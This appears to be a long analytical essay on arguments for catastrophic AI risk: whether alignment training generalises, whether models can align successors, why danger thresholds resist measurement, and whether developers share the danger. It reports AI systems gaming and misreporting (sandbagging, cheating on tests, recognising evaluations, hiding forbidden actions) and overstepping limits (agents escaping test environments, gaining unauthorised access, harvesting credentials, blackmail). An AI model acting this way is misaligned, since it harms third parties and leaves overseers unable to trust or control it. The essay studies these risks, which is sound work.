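Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, so its later experience is informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey, who works on the company's team studying what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026). Efforts to shape Claude's character, Lindsey reported, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update gives no rate or controlled comparison for this judgement, which comes from people close to the work and is compatible with the successes that Kutasov and colleagues measured.

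Lindsey also mentions failures outside the laboratory, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such failures may become harder to spot, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves humans and monitoring programs less to read.

OpenAI researchers found more hopeful evidence. They used a small amount of reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, law and other subjects, and the benefits appeared to spread beyond those conversations.

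The evidence supports a modest version of premise 3, that alignment methods are not reliable. Some training carries over well and some hardly at all, and researchers usually find out which by trying it. That is tolerable while failures do little harm. But all of these experiments took place below the danger threshold, so they can't show whether the successful methods would hold above it.

### Could any evidence count against the argument?

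Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nothing could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness proves little, since developers trained it until it seemed friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, a possibility they say nobody should take seriously without specific evidence. They add that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares do cite, such as blackmail and antisemitic rants, looks human, which fits poorly with the theory that AIs have alien drives.

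The critics asked for experiments that can come out either way, and the mechanism behind the argument can be tested like this today. Højmark and colleagues could have found no gap between their two copies of o3, and vigji did find none in Olmo 3. Pointing to such tests is a better reply than the common one, which a reader makes in the comments below the essay, that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so the case for them has to be logical and not empirical. That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that the evidence we can collect now won't decide the matter.

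The same experiments give some reason to doubt the book's strongest claim, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Anyone who believes this should be surprised that 3 million tokens of advice improve a model's conduct in situations that look nothing like the advice. The claim could still be right about superintelligence, but its supporters haven't said what result in a weaker system would change their minds.

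The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust coworkers partly because people have thousands of years of experience with each other, and because nobody selected our coworkers from millions of candidates for seeming trustworthy. Developers do select models for seeming friendly, so a model's friendliness is some evidence that it can be trusted, but weaker evidence than a coworker's.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the analogy with evolution. Evolution could influence a human brain only through a small genome, they say, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They compare training to upbringing, where a child raised among people who all condemn lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". This is a good objection to the story about sucralose, but it doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation, because the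 agent that ran past the coin was trained in the same fine-grained way. Precise control over the weights doesn't help much if the intended goal and similar goals get the same score in training.

### How human-like would safe motivations have to be?

Another commenter on the essay calls the dispute over alien drives a red herring, because an ordinary selfish human who became superintelligent might be just as dangerous. Carlsmith has raised the related question of how human-like an AI system's motivations need to be for it to be safe.

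If a superintelligence were to reshape the world according to its preferences, almost any mismatch with ours might be disastrous, so alignment would require a nearly perfect copy of human values. Carlsmith sets a lower target, which is that the system's motivations must be good enough to prevent rogue behaviour on dangerous inputs. An accountant can have baffling tastes in music and food and still be entirely reliable with a client's money. An AI system might similarly have strange preferences but never deceive people or resist correction to satisfy them.

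This makes alignment look much more achievable, and it fits the way developers work, since they can train directly for honesty and obedience. Pessimists answer that the refusal to go rogue must carry over to situations outside training. A system far more capable than its trainers will find actions they never thought to forbid, and whether it recognises these as going rogue depends on what it actually learned from its examples. The same training record is consistent with both "never deceive your supervisor" and "never do what a supervisor would catch". Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet, but nobody can yet check on safe inputs alone that a system meets it.

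### Could each generation of models align the next?

Many researchers hope that AI will do much of the remaining work on alignment. People would align a model slightly more capable than today's, which would help them align its successor, and so on. No human would then have to align a superintelligence directly.

The early results are impressive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it on a smaller model for about half an hour and used the results to improve the method. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse.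 Giving the agents the humans' ideas at the start didn't help.

But existing tests could already measure these problems. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where people have to judge the work themselves and may miss errors. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study, acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to particular failures, is "enormously challenging". Measuring whether a model would behave well on dangerous inputs is about as hard as any measurement in the field.

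The plan also assumes that the helper is aligned well enough. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their training examples because the more powerful Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove. Having Claude rewrite the responses to fit the constitution helped, since misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 percent without that step. But using an older scoring model to select examples made the results worse, which the researchers caught because they had a test for it. The older model was probably poor at recognising good behaviour.

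Uncaught errors could build up from one generation of models to the next. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing on the intended goals, the chance that all ten generations would do so would be about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent per generation, it would be only about 90 percent. The real odds could be higher if later models found and repaired earlier ones' mistakes, or lower if a misaligned model hid its mistakes.

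Finally, AI systems helping with alignment research have to solve the hard problems before they or their successors become dangerous. If AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, alignment solutions and dangerous capabilities still arrive in the same order, and people have less time to check the results. A developer could devote more of its AI labour to safety, and might slow its other work while it did so. To know how long it could safely wait before doing that, it would have to know how far its current models were from the danger threshold.

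## Why can nobody say in advance where the threshold lies?

To measure that distance, a developer needs to know how capable its models are and how capable a model has to be to cause a global catastrophe. It can roughly estimate the first, but nobody has measured the second, because measuring it directly would require a catastrophe to happen.

Engineers can sometimes use theory to predict a threshold before they reach it. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they counted neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium. They used the rise in the counts to predict roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They could do this because they knew from physics how the counts should behave near the critical point. No such theory connects an AI model's test scores to its ability to overpower human control.

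### What a test can establish

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice computer network has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have had too few attempts, the wrong tools or a badly worded instruction. It may also have refused, since developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, or it may have done badly on purpose.

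The conditions of a test can hide how fast AI capabilities are improving. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But one of its four measures, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI thinks this may be because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

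A test score alone can't show whether a model deliberately underperformed. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI monitor read GPT-5's written reasoning and helped the testers conclude that the model probably wasn't holding back. The monitor also caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist for further confidence that the results weren't misleading. Because a model's limits are so hard to prove, some companies adopt safeguards once they can't rule out a dangerous ability.

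Test scores can also make models look better than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models should manage, based on extrapolation from benchmarks, with the length they managed in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious problem for forecasts that treat an hour of benchmark work as an hour of office work. But the real-work figures don't set an upper bound on what models can do, because real work is messy and some of the failures may come from information the models weren't given.

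Models' ability also varies greatly between kinds of task. METR updated its measurements of AI research skills in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Models are much stronger at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well.

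This unevenness matters because the abilities that would bring a model closest to the danger threshold, such as planning over long periods and choosing what to research next, are among the hardest to grade. An average score would also barely change if a model improved modestly in the one ability holding it back, though according to Aguirre that improvement could be enough to make it dangerous.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often realised when researchers were testing it. OpenAI's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. When a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier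 model, warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### The system that testers do not see

A model's abilities can grow after release even if its weights stay the same. Customers connect it to databases and other software, let it keep notes, or run hundreds of copies that check each other's work. They can also pay for more computing time per problem. An afternoon of testing may therefore not reveal whether a thousand copies could cause a catastrophe in a month.

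Developers have the largest computing budgets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computation than the public does. They also have stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz says one could still argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's rate of progress had hardly changed apart from a single jump, but not once the internal models are included.

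Even people with inside access struggle to tell whether a company has crossed a level it defined for itself. Anthropic's safety policy sets a trigger level for AI-driven acceleration at twice the pace of progress before AI contributed much to research. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that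 the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the trigger level for acceleration, though Cotra thought it already had. This dispute was about a ratio with a written definition, which the danger threshold lacks.

Surveying employees doesn't settle much either. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. They also cited their own earlier research showing how difficult it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

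### How fast capability is rising

In November 2026, METR published two analyses that bear on how quickly developers are approaching the threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

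Estimates of how much AI progress has accelerated are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and its models are starting to reach the top of those benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

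In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody credited AI assistants at the time. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the speed-up now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders who have only the public curve therefore have no good way to choose between the two explanations.

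If METR is right, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If better methods used to supply 60 percent of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate. Testing new methods also takes computing power. In a simple model where researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers sped up by four to nine times, or perhaps ten now that they have used up some of the easier ideas.

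Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls that extrapolation "naive". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The forecasting record is a better reason for humility, because people who follow the field for a living were wrong about its present speed. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

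The second analysis concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

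This too may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, says that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that two years of normal human research may then have paid off at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have discussed the possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

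Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. That stage can greatly affect capability. Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two models had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

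The opposite mismatch appeared this year, when loss broke its trend but two broad capability indices did not. As an explanation, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, a hypothesis covered in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a perfect forecast of loss would not predict a model's abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's chart, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

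None of these figures shows how far away the danger threshold is. But wherever it lies, faster progress leaves less time to find and fix alignment problems. If the threshold was four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at twice the pace.

### What survival proves

So far, every increase in AI capability has passed without a global catastrophe. Whether this should make us more confident that the next one will be safe depends on what we believed at the start.

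Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no danger threshold exists. If one does exist, it is equally likely to lie at each of the next ten steps in capability, so each step has a 5 percent chance of being the threshold. Imagine choosing one of twenty sealed envelopes at random. Ten are numbered from 1 to 10, for the step where the threshold lies, and ten are blank, meaning there is no threshold. Each safe step rules out one numbered envelope. After *k* safe steps, 20 − *k* envelopes remain, and one of them has the number of the next step. The chance that the next step crosses the threshold is therefore 1/(20 − *k*), while the chance that any threshold remains is (10 − *k*)/(20 − *k*).

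| Safe steps so far | Chance that a threshold still lies ahead | Chance that the next step crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

After nine safe steps, we are much more confident that there was never any threshold, yet the next step is nearly twice as dangerous as the first one was. The total remaining danger is smaller, but it is concentrated in fewer steps. An optimist who says that the doomsayers look less and less credible could therefore be using the same table as a pessimist who says that the next step is the riskiest yet.

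A different starting belief reverses the trend. Suppose every step carries the same unknown risk, and any value from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. The chance of surviving *k* steps is then 1/(*k* + 1). After *k* safe steps, the chance that the next one is fatal is 1/(*k* + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. This risk starts at 50 percent, falls to 14 percent after five safe steps and reaches 9.1 percent after nine. At that point both starting beliefs give the same risk for the next step, but it has been rising under the first and falling under the second. Even under the second, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, although each step looks safer than the last.

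The record helps only a little in choosing between the two beliefs. Nine safe steps had a 55 percent chance under the first belief and only a 10 percent chance under the second, so they count in favour of the first. But the second belief put the risk of step one very high, and a milder version fits the record almost as well as the first belief does. If the chance of surviving *k* steps is 10/(*k* + 10), nine safe steps had a 53 percent chance. The risk of the next step is then 5 percent and falling, compared with 9.1 percent and rising under the first belief. A developer deciding whether to continue would want to know which of these two views is right, but can't learn that from nine safe steps.

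The ladder in the dark fits the first belief better, since each rung is higher than any before it. The second belief fits repeated exposure to the same danger, like driving the same road every day. AI development has some of both, because companies build new models and keep running old ones. There is also no natural definition of a "step". If developers now take two steps in the time they used to take one, the risk over that time roughly doubles. In the first example, after five safe steps, it would rise from 6.7 to 13.3 percent.

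### When a warning would help

We might learn more from smaller accidents than from a clean record. A warning sign is useful if it is more likely when the threshold is close than when it is far away. Take the first example after five safe steps, when the next step has a 6.7 percent chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose a minor accident has an 80 percent chance of happening before that step if the step would cross the threshold, and a 20 percent chance if it would not. An accident would then raise our estimate to 22 percent, and the absence of one would lower it to 1.8 percent.

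Now suppose that a system near the threshold is good at hiding its failures, so that we would see an accident only 10 percent of the time if the threshold is at the next step, and still 20 percent of the time otherwise. A period without accidents now raises the estimate slightly, to 7.4 percent, and an accident lowers it to 3.4 percent. Each observation moves the estimate in the opposite direction from before, and we can't tell which assumption is right by counting accidents.

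Warnings would help most where people understand the process well enough to measure how near they are to the threshold, as Fermi's team did. The AI system that copies itself across stolen computers is a promising case, because its tipping point is known to be an average of one replacement per copy. If outbreaks of successive models averaged 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.9 before dying out, people could see the threshold approaching before a catastrophe. The estimate would cover only that one danger, and only while defences stayed the same. A system that waits to act until it can succeed might produce no warnings at all.

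People can also remove a warning sign without removing its cause. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was right to learn from the incident this way, and the improvement may be entirely real. But, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail, a score of 0 percent on a test for a known fault is little evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

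People can come to see even a clear warning as reassuring if no disaster follows. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers found that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On one flight the gas burned a third of the way through a seal, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the disaster, pointed out that the designers had never meant the seals to erode. AI developers could make this mistake less likely by writing down, before they train a model, which failures they would treat as a reason to stop.

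## Why are developers exposed to the danger they create?

Premise 5 of the argument, shared exposure, is that a catastrophic loss of control over AI would endanger its developers too. With most dangerous technologies, the people who decide to take a risk bear little of it themselves, just as the managers who approved Challenger's last launch were not on board.

A factory's owners can avoid nearly all of the harm it causes. From the 1930s to the 1960s, the Chisso chemical company released mercury into the bay at Minamata, Japan, and poisoned fishing families who ate from it, but its executives in Tokyo could eat fish from elsewhere. Distance also protected the crew that bombed Hiroshima, who flew home after the attack. But distance protects people less as more bombs are used. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory,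 estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the whole atmosphere.

A reactor accident hurts the reactor's operators first, then people in the surrounding region. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion killed two workers almost at once, and radiation sickness killed 28 more staff and firefighters within months. The Soviet government evacuated over 100,000 people. The officials who had approved the design were in Moscow, hundreds of kilometres away.

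The harm from losing control of an AI system would not be confined to a chosen target or region. Unlike a bomb, which goes where its owner sends it, an AI system that has escaped its developers' control has stopped doing what they want, so it has no particular reason to spare them. If it acted against people because they might switch it off, its developers would be obvious targets because they know how to do that.

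### Distance, money and bunkers

A copy of an AI system in Singapore is as capable as the original in San Francisco, so distance doesn't protect people from it the way it protects them from smoke and radiation, which thin out as they spread.

Wealth would not help much either, because it is a claim on other people that courts, banks and police enforce. If nobody could make an AI system obey a court order, a majority shareholding in the company that built it would be worth very little.

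Insurance works when the many people who escape a disaster pay the few who don't, so it fails when everyone suffers at once. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US regulators so it could sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

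Shelters help people wait out temporary dangers, such as nuclear fallout, so they would not protect developers from a permanent loss of control over AI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (reported in Fortune, 2025). He wanted protection from governments that might want the technology, not from the AI. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman about a bunker in October 2023, he said he had "structures" but added, according to Business Insider, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong".

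### Closest to the system

Developers use their models before anyone else, and often give them more access than a customer would. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) focused on use inside the company or a major government, where it thought the model could probably do the most.

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and rising share of its code and increasingly perform its safety research. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models, and the company would be harmed before any customer.

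In the accidents so far, though, outsiders were the first victims. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

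In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had still been able to shut the agents down. The harm to OpenAI was mostly embarrassment and delay, while the intrusions happened on other people's computers. Developers are vulnerable to sabotage from within because they work so closely with their AI systems, but other people may be hurt first.

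### Where the exposure is not shared

AI could do enormous harm even if people never lost control of it. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals in another country, the people who built it would probably be physically safe.

Concentration of power could even leave developers better off. If a company built a superintelligence that reliably did what its leaders wanted, they could use it to spy on opponents, ruin competitors and intimidate governments. Solving alignment would remove the danger that developers share with everyone else, but it would leave this one, which they don't share. Dario Amodei has acknowledged this kind of problem, warning that AI companies are themselves a risk to humanity (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk*).

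Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity can probably survive misuse, war and extreme concentrations of power, and they treat permanent disempowerment by AI as a greater and less reversible danger. This ranking is sensible, but it also means that developers share the danger from only some of these risks.

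A partial disaster can also harm people unevenly. If an AI system shut down one country's power and payments for a month, a developer elsewhere might lose only some customers. The newsletter Interconnects treats complete extinction as too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks seriously. Anyone who agrees should put little weight on developers' shared exposure to the danger, because the disasters they expect are the kind that harm people unevenly.

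Developers share the financial risk of smaller disasters. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A company can therefore lose business because of a rival's accident, though that is much less severe than the outcome in premise 5.

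### The atmospheric ignition question

Scientists have faced a danger like this before. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with each other, releasing enough energy to set off the nuclei around them, until the reaction spread around the world and killed the physicists along with their enemies.

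In the Los Alamos report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated whether a nuclear reaction could spread through the atmosphere. It would spread only if each newly heated region of air gained energy faster than it lost it, so they compared the two rates at different temperatures.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed that any two nuclei that collided hard enough would react, and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, a very large amount for a pair of nuclei. The main energy loss came from radiation that hot electrons give off, which escapes because the air is transparent to it. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose to exaggerate the danger.

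Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, at one point to a factor of only about 2.5. But heating enough air that much would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, light would also collide with the fast electrons and carry away more of their energy, which would stop the reaction.

The physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. They were more concerned about a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres, since the shock and radioactive contamination might still be "catastrophic on a world-wide scale". They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

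Häggström, who sees the episode as the one striking predecessor of today's gamble with AI, does not find that ending reassuring. However, the report dates from 1946, and the first nuclear test took place in July 1945, so the physicists must have relied on earlier work when they went ahead. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

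Häggström compares the report's ending with what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources autonomously, and added that further research was needed. The wording is similar, but the physicists were in a much stronger position. They didn't know how readily nitrogen reacts, but they knew where that number belonged in the calculation, so they could use a pessimistic value and check whether the conclusion still held. AI developers have no such calculation. They also face the question again with each new model, whereas the properties of nitrogen don't change from one bomb to the next.

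### What developers say about their own risk

Without a calculation, developers can offer only judgements. Amodei gave the best-known one on October 6, 2023, in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. Scher and colleagues quote him as seeing a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This wording includes catastrophes that humanity survives and could include disasters that people cause by misusing AI, though journalists often report the figure as his probability that AI destroys humanity.

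Amodei later moved to the top of that range. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", a remark repeated in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He also wrote that nothing in it was meant to "communicate certainty or even likelihood".

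Altman's best-known statements contain no numerical probability. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in awestover, *AI xrisk*). In January 2023 he told the newsletter StrictlyVC that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*).

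Altman's emphasis has since varied. By October 2025 he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). On September 2, 2026, in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said "we are just sailing in unknown waters", that things had gone "quite well so far", and that he wanted to avoid both blind optimism and "doomerism".

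Six days later, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues publicly backed him, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces all three posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

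Two qualifications were often left out as the posts spread. Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

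The following day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board. Axios reports that he expects people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that if this happened, "most people could die". He gave no number and did not say that everyone could die.

Some critics took the warnings as advertising for a company about to sell shares. That explanation fits a chief executive's interviews better than it fits Coxon's decision to give up his job. The share prospectus is weak evidence either way, because US law requires companies to disclose whatever might seriously hurt their investors. Anthropic did tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company covered the subject briefly and played down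 the danger considerably.

The developers' figures are also close to other researchers' estimates. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. This agreement is limited evidence that the figures are right, because neither group had a way to calculate them. Axios suggests that inside a lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures also refer to different events over different periods, so averaging them would not produce a better estimate.

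### A tiny share of the harm

Suppose 100 people decide whether to build a model that has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If they build it, the expected number of deaths is 10 among themselves and about 800 million worldwide. Each of them faces the same risk as a farmer in Bolivia, but together they account for only one in 80 million of the expected deaths.

A 10 percent chance of dying is enormous by ordinary standards, so even a completely selfish developer has a strong reason to care about it. But that reason would be just as strong if the model threatened only the 100 people in the room, because a completely selfish developer gives no weight to the other 8 billion people.

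Caring about friends and family barely changes the proportions. If each of the 100 also counted 19 people they love, the group would cover 2,000 lives, with 200 expected deaths, or one in 4 million of the total. Including future generations would make the share even smaller, although Häggström now considers them an impractical detour in arguing for action on AI risk.

The gap matters most when the risk is small. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Each decision-maker's own risk of dying is about the same as from driving a few hundred miles, which few people would cancel a trip to avoid. Among all 100 decision-makers, the expected number of deaths is 0.0001.

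These figures assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If it killed 60 percent of people at random, expected deaths would fall to 6 among the decision-makers and 480 million worldwide, and the decision-makers' share would still be one 80-millionth. If money or advance warning then halved their own risk, expected deaths among them would fall to 3, while the worldwide figure would barely change. They would also receive far more than one 80-millionth of the profits if the model worked, which is one reason their exposure may not deter them.

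## Why might shared danger fail to stop a race?

Many developers may risk a catastrophe that would kill them too because they think it is unlikely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites data on more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control. About half or more therefore gave lower estimates. People who think the danger is high are also more likely to leave, as Jacob Coxon did, so those still building are probably more optimistic than the people who have thought about the danger.

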